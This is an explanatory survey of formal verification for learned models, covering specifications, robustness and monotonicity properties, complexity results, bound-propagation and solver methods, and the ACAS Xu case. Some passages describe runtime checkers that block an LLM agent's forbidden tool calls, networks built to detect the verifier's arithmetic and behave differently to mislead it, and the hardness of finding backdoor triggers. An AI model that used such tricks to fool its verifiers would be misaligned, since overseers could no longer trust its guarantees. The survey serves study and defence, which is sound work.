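# Formal guarantees for learned models that predict or act

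## What does it mean to guarantee a property of a learned model?

A formal guarantee for a learned model is a proof, or a bound with a stated probability, that the model satisfies a precisely written property. Proofs about programs are older than machine learning. In 1949 Alan Turing proved that a small program for computing factorials always stops and returns the factorial of its input. Engineers now use automatic tools to prove weaker properties of much larger programs. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (Urban and Miné, 2021) describes a tool that checks that aircraft software of a few million lines has no run-time errors.

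Learned models fit this tradition awkwardly, because nobody writes them line by line and often nobody can define the task. In *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, Albarghouthi (2021) calls it unrealistic to prove a network correct in Turing's sense, which means proving that it faithfully implements a mathematical definition. Translating English into Hindi, for example, has no such definition. We can still specify particular things a network should or should not do, and prove that it meets those requirements.

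A learned model is a function with adjustable numbers called parameters. Training changes the parameters until the function does well on a set of examples. After training, the parameters are fixed, so people can reason about the model as they would about any other mathematical function. Most of the research concerns neural networks, which build the function from many simple steps. Albarghouthi's smallest example, f(x) = max(0, 2x + 1), multiplies the input by 2, adds 1, and replaces a negative result with zero. An image classifier can have more than a hundred million parameters, but most of its steps are of this kind. Language models usually pick the next word partly at random, but the probabilities are still a fixed function of the text so far. A guarantee applies to only one setting of the parameters, so if the owner trains the model further, the old proof does not cover the new function.

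Learned models differ in what their output is for. A classifier puts its input into one of a fixed set of classes. A predictor gives an estimate or forecast rather than an action. A policy maps what an agent observes to the action it takes, and engineers call it a controller when it steers a physical system. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a yearly competition for verification tools whose 30 benchmarks include all three. Some of the networks recognise traffic signs, others estimate how much useful life an aircraft part has left from a window of sensor measurements, and one steers an aircraft along a taxiway.

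The term "behaviour model" covers both sides of this division. It means a learned model of what an agent does, which can be either a forecast of someone else's actions, such as where a cyclist will go, or a policy for choosing one's own. The two need different guarantees because a wrong forecast causes harm only when a person or system acts on it.

### Properties of outputs and properties of runs

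A property, or specification, is a precise statement about a model's inputs and outputs, or about its runs, that is either true or false. For a single use of a model it normally has two halves. The precondition picks out a set of inputs, and the postcondition states what must hold of the output for every input in that set. Albarghouthi writes them in braces on either side of the computation:

{ x ≤ 0.1 }  r ← x + 1  { r ≤ 1 }

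This property is false because the input x = 0.1 meets the precondition but gives r = 1.1, which breaks the postcondition. One such input, called a counterexample, is enough to disprove a property.

A more serious example is a collision-avoidance network for unmanned aircraft. The network takes distances, speeds and angles as input and scores each possible manoeuvre, and the aircraft follows the one with the lowest score. One property that researchers check is roughly that if the other aircraft is at least 55,947 feet away and slow, and one's own is fast, then the score for doing nothing stays below 1,500. The property is meant to stop the aircraft from reacting unnecessarily to distant traffic. It does not guarantee this, because another manoeuvre could still score lower than doing nothing, but stating the property exactly lets anyone see the gap.

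A policy acts repeatedly, and its actions change what it observes next, so many of the properties people want it to have concern whole runs. A trace is the sequence of states and actions in one run of a system. Every property of traces is a combination of two basic types of property.

A safety property requires that something bad never happens. A cash machine must never pay out before the customer has entered a PIN. Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, give the modern counterpart, a customer-service agent built on a language model that must identify a customer before it opens any order. In temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order and timing of events, a simple version of the rule is:

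always (not authenticated → no access)

If the agent opens an order for a stranger at its second step, the trace up to that step already violates the property, and nothing the agent does afterwards can change that. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) calls such a beginning a "bad prefix", which is the standard term. It also uses the standard definition that a property is a safety property exactly when every trace that violates it has a bad prefix.

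Liveness is the other type. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, for instance that a lift comes to everyone who has called it:

always (called → eventually arrives)

No finite trace can refute the claim that the lift will eventually arrive, since even after an hour's wait it may still come. With a deadline, the claim becomes a safety property, because "the lift arrives within three minutes" is refuted once three minutes pass without the lift. Ray proved that a gate which allows or blocks each action before it takes effect, and which never interferes with a compliant run, can enforce only safety properties. Such a gate cannot enforce a rule that every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation, because there is no way to tell at the moment of payment whether the confirmation will come.

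Relational properties involve comparing several inputs or runs. For example, a larger house should never get a lower price estimate than a smaller one.

### Local robustness, the standard property

Most research on verifying networks has dealt with one property. Local robustness requires that small changes to one given input do not change the output by more than a stated amount. For a classifier the permitted amount is no change of label at all. Write fᵢ(x) for the score that the network gives to class i, x₀ for the given input and ε for the size of the permitted change. The property is then:

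for every x with ‖x − x₀‖∞ ≤ ε:  argmaxᵢ fᵢ(x) = argmaxᵢ fᵢ(x₀)

Here ‖x − x₀‖∞ is the largest change to any single number in the input, and argmax gives the class with the highest score. For a predictor that outputs a single number, the second half becomes |f(x) − f(x₀)| ≤ δ, where δ is the error the user can tolerate.

The property became prominent through image classification. In *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2016) began with the problem that such tasks "do not have a formal specification in the usual sense". Ideally the network should agree with a human observer, but nobody can write down the function by which a human recognises a cat. However, a picture of a cat with slightly altered pixels is still a picture of a cat. So Huang and colleagues assumed a region around one image in which every picture deserves the same label, and checked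 whether the network gives them all the same label. The check was also urgent, because researchers had found that changes too small for the eye to notice could make highly accurate networks mistake a car for a bird or a frog.

Testing cannot settle the question because there are too many possible inputs to test. One benchmark in the 2026 competition uses small colour pictures of 3,072 numbers each and lets every number move up or down by 1/255, a single brightness level. Even counting only pictures that an ordinary image file can store, one picture has up to 3³⁰⁷² variants, a number with 1,466 digits.

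Local robustness is a fairly weak property, though. As defined above, it refers to whatever label the network gives x₀, so a network that stably mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign satisfies it. Some researchers instead fix the correct label in advance, as in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026). The property also covers only inputs near x₀, so a proof about one picture of a cat gives no information about the next picture. *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (2022) describes this approach as "data-as-specification", because individual data points serve as the specification when there is no definition. This makes sense for recognizing cats, but it is much less clearly the right choice for a model of bearing wear or a braking policy, where engineers know some of the rules that a good answer must obey.

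### Claim, assumptions and strength

Every guarantee has three parts: a claim, the assumptions it depends on, and a strength. The claim is the property with its numbers filled in. "This network is robust" is not yet a claim because it doesn't specify the inputs or the size of the change.

In practice, guarantees most often fail because their assumptions don't hold. Some of these assumptions concern the model's environment. *A Formalization of Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) treats robustness as a problem with three parts: the system (the network), its environment (the adversary), and the specification. A proof against an adversary who shifts pixel values does not cover one who rotates the picture. A model that is part of a larger machine needs more assumptions. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) recommend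 writing them out as a contract that states, for example, the sensor quality and response times under which a component should deliver its promised outputs. They add that such a contract documents expectations and is not in itself a guarantee.

Other assumptions concern the computer. Proofs usually treat the network as a function on exact real numbers, while the deployed network computes with rounded ones. For example, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ comes out as 0 in single precision and 1 in double precision. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks that detect the precision or the order of the arithmetic on the machine they run on, and change their behaviour accordingly. Every verifier they tested could be misled this way. A failure this large seems unlikely to happen by accident, but a dishonest supplier could arrange one, so the assumption matters most when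 the user does not trust the supplier.

Strength is the range of cases that the claim covers. Take a network that estimates the remaining life of a bearing from vibration readings.

- For all inputs: whenever the vibration exceeds a certain level, the estimate is below 100 hours. A proof can establish this for every reading that meets the precondition.
- With a stated probability: for a new bearing, the true remaining life lies within the interval around the estimate with probability 95%. This needs data on past errors, and it needs the new bearing to resemble the old ones.
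- Only on the cases tested: the estimate was within ten hours of the truth for each of 5,000 test bearings. That is evidence, and often good evidence, but it guarantees nothing about bearing 5,001.

The guarantees in the list cover different things, so they have no simple ranking. The proof covers the worst case but concerns only the network's output. No analysis of the network alone can show that an estimate is true, because the function does not include the real bearing. The probabilistic statement does cover the real bearing, but it is wrong one time in twenty and fails altogether if the factory changes its steel. A bound can also be correct but useless. Ray's probabilistic certificate for a gate that screens an agent's actions limits how often violations get through, and in some cases the only way to meet the limit is to block every action.

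For proofs there is the further question of whether to trust the tool. A verifier takes a network and a property and returns one of three verdicts: proved, violated (normally with a counterexample), or unknown. It is sound if it never declares a false property proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it always reaches a correct verdict of proved or violated. Soundness alone is cheap, since a program that always answers "unknown" has it. Urban and Miné treat it nonetheless as the requirement that all formal methods share, while many useful tools give up completeness and accept that they will sometimes fail to prove a true property. (Szász and colleagues use "complete" more loosely, for any verifier that returns "true" for every true property. By that standard a search for counterexamples that reports success whenever it finds none is complete, though badly unsound.)

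The scoring rules of the 2026 competition reflect the same priority. Tools earned 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and nothing for "unknown", and they lost 150 points for a wrong verdict. When two tools disagreed, the burden of proof fell on the one that reported a violation. That is fair, because the organisers can check a counterexample by running the network once on that input and looking at the output. A verdict of "proved" covers infinitely many inputs and has no such quick test.

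### Four points at which a property can enter

Engineers can establish a property of a model at four stages of its life cycle, and the stage they choose largely determines what kind of guarantee they get.

The earliest stage at which to work toward a guarantee is design or training. A designer can choose a structure that makes a violation impossible. For instance, if a network only multiplies by non-negative weights and its activation functions never decrease, its output cannot fall when an input rises. Training can also reward the network for being easy to verify as well as accurate. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* studies this method, called certified training. It makes a later proof more likely to succeed, but the proof is still needed.

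The second point for proof is after training, when a verifier analyses the finished network. Urban and Miné found in 2021 that the great majority of formal methods for machine learning applied at this stage, and only a few dealt with training or data preparation.

The third is statistical calibration. The engineer leaves the network as it is, measures its errors on fresh data, and uses them to set a margin or threshold that holds with a chosen probability. Calibration can apply to actions as well as forecasts. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026), for example, lets users specify an acceptable level of risk before they deploy a policy.

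The last is enforcement during operation. Kamath and colleagues place a checker between a language model and the tools it can call. The checker keeps the trace so far and tests whether each proposed call would break a rule. If it would, the language model has to generate another. This requires no proof about the language model, which is a large advantage when the model is far too big for any verifier. The guarantee applies only to the model and the checker together, because the model may still propose forbidden calls.

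## Which properties can be stated when the model is not an image classifier?

Even where engineers can't define the right answer for every input, they may know which way it should move when a reading rises, which limits it must not cross, or which equations it must satisfy. They can state each of these as a property.

### An estimator of bearing life

Collins Aerospace, which makes aircraft equipment, supplied the verification competition with three networks that estimate the remaining useful life of a mechanical part such as a bearing. With these estimates, maintenance crews could replace a part when it is nearly worn out instead of on a fixed schedule. Each network takes a window of successive sensor readings, 400 to 800 numbers in all, and returns one number. Ladner and colleagues list robustness, monotonicity and "if-then" ranges as the properties to check.

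For a predictor, local robustness limits how far the estimate may move. Ducoffe (2024), in *Robustness Verification*, writes this as a single inequality. For one output it is:

max over z in Ω of max( f(z) − u, l − f(z) ) ≤ 0

Ω is the set of perturbed inputs, for example all those within 5% of a given input, and l and u are the lowest and highest acceptable outputs. The inequality holds exactly when every input in Ω produces an output within these limits. The limits need not be equally far from the original estimate. For a bearing, it makes sense to set the upper limit closer to the estimate than the lower one, because overestimating the bearing's life is more dangerous than underestimating it.

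In the Collins benchmark, between 2 and 16 readings may change by 5% to 40%. Sixteen readings are at most 4% of the window, so a proof does not cover noise in every reading. The larger changes may also be ones that should alter the estimate, since a 40% rise in vibration might mean that the bearing has got worse. This problem hardly arises with slightly altered pictures.

Monotonicity uses what engineers know about direction. Suppose that a reading such as vibration rises with wear. Let x₀ be a window from the test data, and let x be the same window with that reading shifted upward. The property is then:

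f(x) ≤ f(x₀)

Under this property, more wear must not lead to a longer estimated life. The benchmark uses shifts of 5% to 20%. Because x₀ is fixed, the engineer can compute f(x₀) beforehand, which makes the property easy to write. But the property compares each shifted estimate only with f(x₀), so it doesn't stop the estimate from rising between two shifts. For example, a network passes if it estimates 300 hours at x₀, 200 hours after a 10% shift and 250 hours after a 20% shift.

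An if-then property requires the estimate to lie in an expected range whenever the inputs lie in given ranges:

a ≤ x ≤ b → c ≤ f(x) ≤ d

The rule that heavy vibration implies an estimate below 100 hours is an if-then property. Such properties are important because they exclude a trivial solution. A network that always answers "500 hours" passes every robustness and monotonicity check because its output never changes. Only a property that specifies actual values can rule it out. Kirov and Rollini (2024), in *Benchmark*, call stability and monotonicity "non-functional requirements", which fits, since neither concerns whether the estimate is right.

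Aviation engineers want such properties because their usual methods work badly on networks. Cofer (2023), in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, points out that tests can easily exercise all of a network without revealing unintended behaviour, and that nobody can trace an individual weight back to a requirement. In April 2023 Collins and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published a joint report on formal methods, with the bearing estimator as its worked example. According to EASA's summary, *IPC Project ForMuLA*, formal methods can help assess stability, robustness and intended behaviour for a set of key certification objectives, but the tools still need to scale better. The example was also fairly undemanding, because the estimator's output is used for maintenance on the ground. The industry standard for learned components, ED-324/ARP6983, is still in development,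 as Kirov notes in *Assurance of Machine Learning in Aviation*.

Cofer uses "stability" for what verification researchers call local robustness, and "robustness" for how a system responds near the limits of the conditions it was designed for, so readers can confuse the two meanings of "robustness".

In *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment*, Kirov, Rollini and colleagues (2024) describe how they checked the estimator. Their requirements apply to all inputs, but they replaced each requirement with a set of local properties around points in the test data. They checked these properties by combining a method that can prove them with simulations that search for counterexamples. They left for future work how closely the local checks approximate the global requirements. A bearing that wears in an unfamiliar way could therefore produce readings that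 no proof covers.

### Databases and power grids

Nobody knows a bearing's true remaining life until it fails. The contents of a database, on the other hand, are all available for checking, and this allows a stronger property. A learned index is a network that predicts where in a sorted table the database will find a given key. It is one of the applications in NN4Sys, a benchmark that Lin, He and colleagues, in *NN4SysBench*, assembled from networks used inside computer systems. The property pairs intervals of keys with intervals of positions. If the keys k₁ and k₂ really sit at positions p₁ and p₂, and e is the error that the database can tolerate, one such pair is:

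k₁ ≤ k ≤ k₂ → p₁ − e ≤ f(k) ≤ p₂ + e

This property has an if-then form, but its output range comes from the table itself, so a proof bounds the real error. The database then only has to search a short stretch of the table. The proof no longer holds once someone inserts enough rows to move the keys.

NN4Sys also covers cardinality estimation, which predicts how many rows a query will return, and bitrate selection, which picks the quality of streamed video. Both have error bounds and monotonicity properties. For instance, a query over a wider range of dates cannot match fewer rows. Bitrate selection is a policy, since each choice affects how much video is in the buffer at the next one, but its properties concern one decision at a time.

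The index had to be simplified before any tool could verify it. The original is a tree of networks in which the first network's prediction determines which network runs next. Verifiers could not conveniently handle this switch, so the benchmark uses one larger network trained to do the whole job. A proof about the larger network does not apply to the tree.

For the power-grid benchmark, ml4acopf, the properties come from physics and engineering. Grid operators solve an optimisation problem called AC optimal power flow to decide what each generator should produce. A network can predict the solution from the current loads, but its prediction may be physically impossible. The benchmark checks four types of constraint:

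- Power balance: the net power at each node of the grid equals the sum of the flows on the lines connected to it.
- Thermal limits: the flow on each line stays within that line's limits.
- Generation bounds: each generator's active and reactive power stay within its range.
- Voltage bounds: the voltage magnitude stays between its minimum and maximum.

Write hᵢ(x, f(x)) for the amount by which the prediction breaks constraint i when the loads are x. A learned model rarely satisfies an equation exactly, so the property allows a tolerance τᵢ:

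for every x near x₀: hᵢ(x, f(x)) ≤ τᵢ

Checking this does not require knowing the best solution, so a prediction can obey all four constraints and still waste a lot of money. The benchmark includes the calculation of h as a second part of the network, because the standard file format for properties has no sines or cosines. Its perturbations and tolerances were adjusted until a simple attack no longer easily found a counterexample. That makes it a good test of verifiers, but a grid operator would set the tolerances by what the equipment can withstand.

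### Properties that compare two inputs

The monotonicity check for bearings compares each input with one fixed test window. The rule that engineers have in mind applies to any two windows:

for all x and x′ with x′ = x + t·eᵢ and t ≥ 0: f(x′) ≤ f(x)

Here x′ is the same as x except that input i is larger by t. This is a relational property, so a counterexample must be a pair of inputs, as Boetius and Leue explain in *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties* (2023). Their version of the formula lets the other inputs differ between x and x′. Taken literally, it forces the output to depend on input i alone.

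Other relational properties also put a condition on two inputs and another on the two outputs:

- Lipschitz bound: |f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ K‖x − x′‖ for all x and x′. The constant K limits how fast the output can change.
- Fairness: if x and x′ differ in a sensitive attribute such as gender, and their other attributes are at most ε apart, both get the same class.
- Non-interference: if x and x′ agree on the public inputs, then f(x) = f(x′). The output then reveals nothing about the secret inputs.

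Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*, evaluated a method for checking fairness and global robustness on four networks trained on public datasets. Global robustness extends local robustness to every input. Requiring a classifier to give every input the same label as its close neighbours would force a single label on the whole input space, because labels would agree along any chain of neighbours. Athavale and colleagues therefore require agreement only when the network's confidence in one of the two labels exceeds a threshold. Predictors don't need the threshold, because an estimate can change gradually from one neighbour to the next.

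Wurm (2026) argues in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* that non-interference is too strict for trained models. If the secret correlates with anything in the training data, the network will fail the property, typically by a margin too small to matter. Wurm suggests comparing the outputs for two whole populations instead, which may be much harder to check. A simpler fix is to let f(x) and f(x′) differ by up to a small amount δ. By Wurm's lemma, this version is no harder to classify than the strict one, since it still only requires a condition to hold for all pairs of inputs.

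Ordinary verifiers analyse one network with one input. To handle pairs of inputs, they use self-composition, which combines two copies of the network into one bigger network that takes (x, x′) and returns (f(x), f(x′)). Monotonicity then becomes an ordinary property of the bigger network. Bounding each copy separately is rarely enough to prove it, because if both estimates are only known to lie between 0 and 1,000 hours, either could be larger.

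Until recently people had to merge the copies by hand, because VNN-LIB, the standard format for verification queries, allowed only one network with one input and one output. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, object that this stops a solver from sharing bounds between the copies, and that the merged file is not the one that anybody deploys. Their new version allows several networks in one query. Suppose that a small life estimator takes vibration as its first input and temperature as its second. Leaving out the version line and the input ranges, a monotonicity query looks like this:

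```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input X real [2])
  (declare-output Y real [1]))
(declare-network g (equal-to f)
  (declare-input U real [2])
  (declare-output V real [1]))
(assert (<= X[0] U[0]))
(assert (== X[1] U[1]))
(assert (< Y[0] V[0]))
```

The query describes a counterexample, which is a pair of readings with the same temperature where the one with at least as much vibration gets the longer estimate. If the solver proves that no such pair exists, the network is monotone in vibration. The line "equal-to" means that f and g are the same network. Another keyword, "isomorphic-to", is for networks with the same structure but different weights, such as a model before and after retraining. The 2026 competition included one benchmark for each keyword, both based on aircraft collision-avoidance networks and each with 50 instances.

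Version 2.0 also lets a query refer to values inside the network and gives every query a precise mathematical meaning, which Roy and colleagues formalised in the proof assistant Agda. To handle the rounding problem, it requires users to declare number types. A user who writes "real", as above, explicitly allows the solver to treat the network's arithmetic as exact and accepts that the verdict may be wrong for the rounded network that runs in practice.

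### The cost of checking

Most of these definitions carry over from classifiers to predictors with small changes. Wurm compares how hard the properties are to check for networks made of ReLUs, units that compute max(0, x). Checking monotonicity, counterfactual fairness (changing only the protected attribute never changes the class) or non-interference is co-NP-complete, as is checking that outputs stay within an interval or that two networks compute the same function. A problem is in co-NP if every "no" answer has short evidence that can be checked quickly, such as a counterexample. The complete problems are the hardest in the class, and every known algorithm for them takes exponential time in the worst case.

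The argument for monotonicity is short. Wurm shows how to turn any logical formula of a standard type into a network g with outputs between 0 and 1. If no assignment of true and false satisfies the formula, g is 0 everywhere. Otherwise g equals 1 for some input. Now add an input t between 0 and 1 and build a second network:

M(z, t) = max(0, g(z) − t)

If g is always 0, then M is always 0 and never falls as t rises. If g(z) = 1 for some z, then M falls from 1 to 0 as t goes from 0 to 1. Deciding whether M ever falls is therefore at least as hard as deciding whether the formula is satisfiable, a famously hard problem.

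Wurm concludes that existing solvers can check these properties once someone writes a suitable front end. This is right, but checking two copies of a network can take much longer than checking one, even if both problems are in the same complexity class, because two copies contain twice as many ReLUs. A verifier that has to try both states of every ReLU must check about a million combinations for 20 ReLUs and about a trillion for 40.

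Some questions are harder in principle. A backdoor is a hidden weakness that makes a network give an attacker's chosen answer whenever the input contains a certain trigger, such as a small patch on a picture. Let N be the network, A the set of inputs, j the attacker's class, and G the finite set of values that each part of the patch can take. The question is then:

does some trigger τ with values in G exist such that, for every x in A, N assigns class j to x with τ written over it?

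Robustness has the form "for every input", while this question has the form "there is a trigger such that for every input". The additional "there is" puts the question one level higher in the polynomial hierarchy, and Wurm proved that it is complete for that level. So no method can always settle it with a polynomial number of robustness checks unless the hierarchy collapses, which most theorists think unlikely. A single VNN-LIB query cannot express the question, because a query only checks whether some input satisfies the assertions.

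The proof requires the set of values to be finite. If the trigger can take any real value, the attacker gains options that match neither "true" nor "false" in the underlying formula, and Wurm's argument no longer works. It is not known whether that version is equally hard. Wurm suggests this might be why methods that search over continuous values sometimes report triggers nobody planted.

Uncertain weights also make verification harder. Radiation can flip a bit in memory, and the weights on analog chips are never quite exact, so engineers may want a guarantee that holds for a range of weights. In an ordinary check the weights are fixed numbers, and multiplying an unknown input by a fixed number keeps the problem linear. When the weights are unknown too, the check involves products of unknowns. Deciding whether some fault can drive the network into an unsafe region is then as hard as deciding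 whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. Wurm proved this even for networks without ReLUs, which only add and multiply by weights and for which every previously studied problem is easy. The problem remains this hard even when the tolerances are very small. The proof requires some weights to appear in two places, as they do in the convolutional networks common in image recognition, and the case where each weight appears only once is open.

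### When the definition fits but the meaning does not

Wurm notes that the equivalence between these properties is "about cost and not about meaning". The safeNLP benchmark shows how far the two can come apart. It contains classifiers for sentences, intended for example to recognise when a user is asking whether a chatbot is human. Casadio and the other proposers of the benchmark took each sentence of the class to be recognised and made variants of it. They altered characters and words, and they had a language model rewrite whole sentences. The program Sentence-BERT then turned the variants into embeddings, which are lists of numbers meant to capture meaning. In this benchmark each embedding is a point in 30 dimensions. The proposers drew the smallest box around the variants of each sentence, and the property is:

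for every z with aⱼ ≤ zⱼ ≤ bⱼ in each dimension j: the network assigns z to the right class

Mathematically, this is the same kind of property as robustness to changed pixels, and the same verifiers can check it. Every point in a pixel box is an image a person can look at, and it is easy to believe that all of them show the same cat, but nobody knows what most points in the embedding box represent. A box in 30 dimensions has more than a billion corners, and a corner can combine extreme values from many different variants. Some points may match no sentence, and others may match a sentence with a different meaning, for which the required class would be wrong.

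The box can also be too small to contain a new phrasing of the question. The proof starts from the embedding, so it doesn't cover Sentence-BERT, and it assumes that the rewritten sentences kept their meaning. Such a filter still has to be tested on real questions, including ones that weren't used to draw the boxes.

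## How is a property of a trained network proved?

Most networks that people verify consist of weighted sums and ReLUs. A ReLU is active when its input z is positive, and it then outputs z. Otherwise it is inactive and outputs 0. Once we know which ReLUs are active, the network reduces to a linear function, which is easy to check. But different inputs activate different ReLUs, so the network as a whole is harder to check.

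Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, gives a small network whose purpose is hard to read off from its weights:

f(x₁, x₂) = 0.24·ReLU(0.33x₁ + 0.2x₂) + 0.84·ReLU(−0.1x₁ + 1.13x₂) + 0.97·ReLU(1.03x₁ − 1.03x₂) + 0.07

The network returns close to the larger input for Bollig's three inputs, giving 3.049 for (3, 2), 9.026 for (4, 9) and 92.79 for (4, 93), but it is less accurate for (10, 0), where it returns 10.853. The middle ReLU is active for Bollig's three inputs but switches off when x₂ is less than about 9% of x₁, as it is for (10, 0). A verifier has to cover every such case without being told about it.

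### Bounding and splitting

Verifiers usually search for a counterexample, and they prove the property by showing that there isn't one. The search has four steps:

1. Encode the network as a set of equations, and add the negation of the property.
2. Compute a lower and an upper bound for every neuron, given the allowed inputs.
3. If the bounds rule out the negated property, stop with a proof. If some trial input violates the property, stop with a counterexample.
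4. Otherwise split the problem into cases, and go back to step 2 for each case.

Take a network with one input x between 0 and 1, two ReLUs and the output y = ReLU(2x − 1) + ReLU(1 − 2x). The property is y ≤ 1.5. With the negation added, the encoding is:

0 ≤ x ≤ 1
z₁ = 2x − 1,  a₁ = max(0, z₁)
z₂ = 1 − 2x,  a₂ = max(0, z₂)
y = a₁ + a₂,  y > 1.5

The simplest form of bound propagation uses intervals. Since x lies in [0, 1], both z₁ and z₂ lie in [−1, 1], so a₁ and a₂ lie in [0, 1] and y lies in [0, 2]. This bound doesn't rule out y > 1.5. It is loose because a₁ reaches 1 only at x = 1 and a₂ only at x = 0, while interval arithmetic treats the two as independent.

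So the verifier splits the input range at x = 0.5. For x in [0, 0.5], z₁ is never positive, so a₁ = 0. z₂ lies in [0, 1], so a₂ does too, and y ≤ 1. For x in [0.5, 1], a₂ = 0 and a₁ lies in [0, 1], so again y ≤ 1. The two halves cover every allowed input, so the property holds. If the property were y ≤ 0.8, splitting could not prove it, because x = 0 gives y = 1, a counterexample.

### Linear relaxation

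Better bounds can make the split unnecessary. A method called CROWN bounds each ReLU by straight lines instead of constants. If z lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, then:

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), for any α between 0 and 1

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph. In the example l = −1 and u = 1 for both ReLUs, so a₁ ≤ (z₁ + 1)/2 = x and a₂ ≤ (z₂ + 1)/2 = 1 − x. Adding these gives y ≤ x + (1 − x) = 1, which proves the property without any split. In a deeper network, CROWN substitutes such lines backwards, layer by layer, until only the inputs remain. It uses the upper line where a neuron's coefficient is positive and the lower line where it is negative.

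The slope α of the lower line is a free choice, and it affects how tight the bound is. In the example, slopes of 1 for the first ReLU and 0 for the second give only y ≥ −1, while equal slopes give y ≥ 0, the exact minimum. The refinement called α-CROWN adjusts the slopes by gradient ascent, the same kind of step-by-step improvement used to train networks.

Even with the best slopes, the lines can be too loose. Consider f(x) = ReLU(3x − 1) − 2·ReLU(3x − 2) for x in [0, 1], which never exceeds 1, and suppose we want to prove f(x) ≤ 1.2. The first ReLU is at most 2x and the second is at least α(3x − 2). The best choice is α = 1/3, which gives f(x) ≤ 4/3. A verifier can now split on the first ReLU:

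- Inactive: x ≤ 1/3, so both ReLUs output 0 and f(x) = 0.
- Active: x ≥ 1/3, so the first ReLU equals 3x − 1 exactly. With α = 1/2 for the second, f(x) ≤ (3x − 1) − (3x − 2) = 1.

Both cases satisfy the limit. Researchers call this combination of bounds and case splits branch and bound. Splitting the input range works well when there are only a few inputs, as in aircraft collision avoidance. Images have too many inputs for this, so verifiers usually split on ReLUs instead. A network has finitely many ReLUs, and once a case fixes whether each one is active, a linear solver can decide it. In exact arithmetic, the search therefore always ends with a correct answer. The leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, feeds the conditions from each split back into the bound computation, as Ladner and colleagues describe, and runs it on graphics processors (GPUs).

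### Encodings for general-purpose solvers

Engineers can also hand the whole problem to a solver built for logic or optimisation. An SMT solver (for "satisfiability modulo theories") looks for values that satisfy a logical combination of arithmetic statements. For such a solver, each ReLU with input z and output a becomes an either-or:

(z ≥ 0 and a = z) or (z < 0 and a = 0)

Splitting each of n ReLUs into an active and an inactive case can produce 2ⁿ linear problems. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, built a solver that postpones most of these splits. It extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear problems that repeatedly adjusts variables until all of them are within their bounds. Reluplex temporarily allows a ReLU's output to be inconsistent with its input, then tries to repair the mismatch. It splits a ReLU only after repairing it five times. It also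 tightens the bounds as it runs, and Katz and colleagues often found that after splitting about 10% of the ReLUs, the bounds determined which case applied to each of the others.

A mixed-integer encoding describes the ReLU with linear inequalities and a switch δ that must be 0 or 1:

a ≥ 0,  a ≥ z,  a ≤ uδ,  a ≤ z − l(1 − δ)

If δ = 1, these constraints force a = z, and if δ = 0, they force a = 0. The bounds l and u must be computed beforehand, and tight bounds help the solver a great deal. Such solvers get their first estimate by letting δ take fractional values. Eliminating δ then leaves a ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), which is exactly CROWN's upper line. The methods are therefore more similar than they look, and α,β-CROWN uses a mixed-integer encoding for smaller networks, with bounds from α-CROWN.

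### Why the problem is NP-complete

All these methods take exponential time in the worst case. Deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample is NP-complete, which means that a proposed counterexample is quick to check, but a fast algorithm for finding one would also solve thousands of other problems that nobody knows how to solve fast. The complementary problem, proving that no counterexample exists, is co-NP-complete.

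The quick check in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) starts with a guess about whether each ReLU is active. The remaining problem is a linear program, which a computer can solve in polynomial time.

To show that the problem is hard, Katz and colleagues turned 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem, into a network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃", and the question is whether some choice of true and false satisfies all of them. Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false, and write "not x" as 1 − x. If q₁, q₂ and q₃ are the three parts of a clause, a single ReLU computes the clause:

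c = 1 − ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃)

A clause's value is 1 if at least one of its parts is true and 0 if none is. The network adds up the values of all n clauses, and the sum can reach n only if the formula is satisfiable.

The inputs can be any numbers between 0 and 1, however, so the values in between must be excluded. The network from the worked example does this, because ReLU(2x − 1) + ReLU(1 − 2x) reaches 1 only at x = 0 and x = 1. Katz and colleagues used a different pair of ReLUs for this step, which doesn't work as printed because it allows x = 0.5, and every clause is true when every input is 0.5. The mistake is easy to fix, and the theorem still holds.

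Verification can remain hard when the shape of the network is restricted. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) proves that it is hard even for networks with two layers. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) proves that it stays NP-complete when every layer has only four neurons, provided the network can be deep. These results concern the worst case, and trained networks are often much easier to verify.

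### Collision avoidance, 2017 to 2026

The collision-avoidance networks described earlier belong to ACAS Xu, the best-known test case for verifiers. Its developers first stored its decisions in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, and worried that this was too large for certified aircraft computers, which have little memory. An array of 45 networks could replace the table and take up less than 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLUs in six layers. Its five inputs are the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. Its five outputs score the possible advice, which is "clear of conflict" or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. There is a separate network for each combination of the previous advice and the time until the aircraft are no longer vertically separated.

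Earlier certification work on the system had included 1.5 million simulated encounters. Proofs seemed infeasible because previous verification tools could handle only small networks, such as those with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 units. Katz and colleagues first gave five general-purpose solvers eight simple queries each, with a limit of four hours. Two of the solvers answered no queries, two answered two each, and one answered three. Their own solver, Reluplex, answered all eight, taking at most 93 seconds on any one query.

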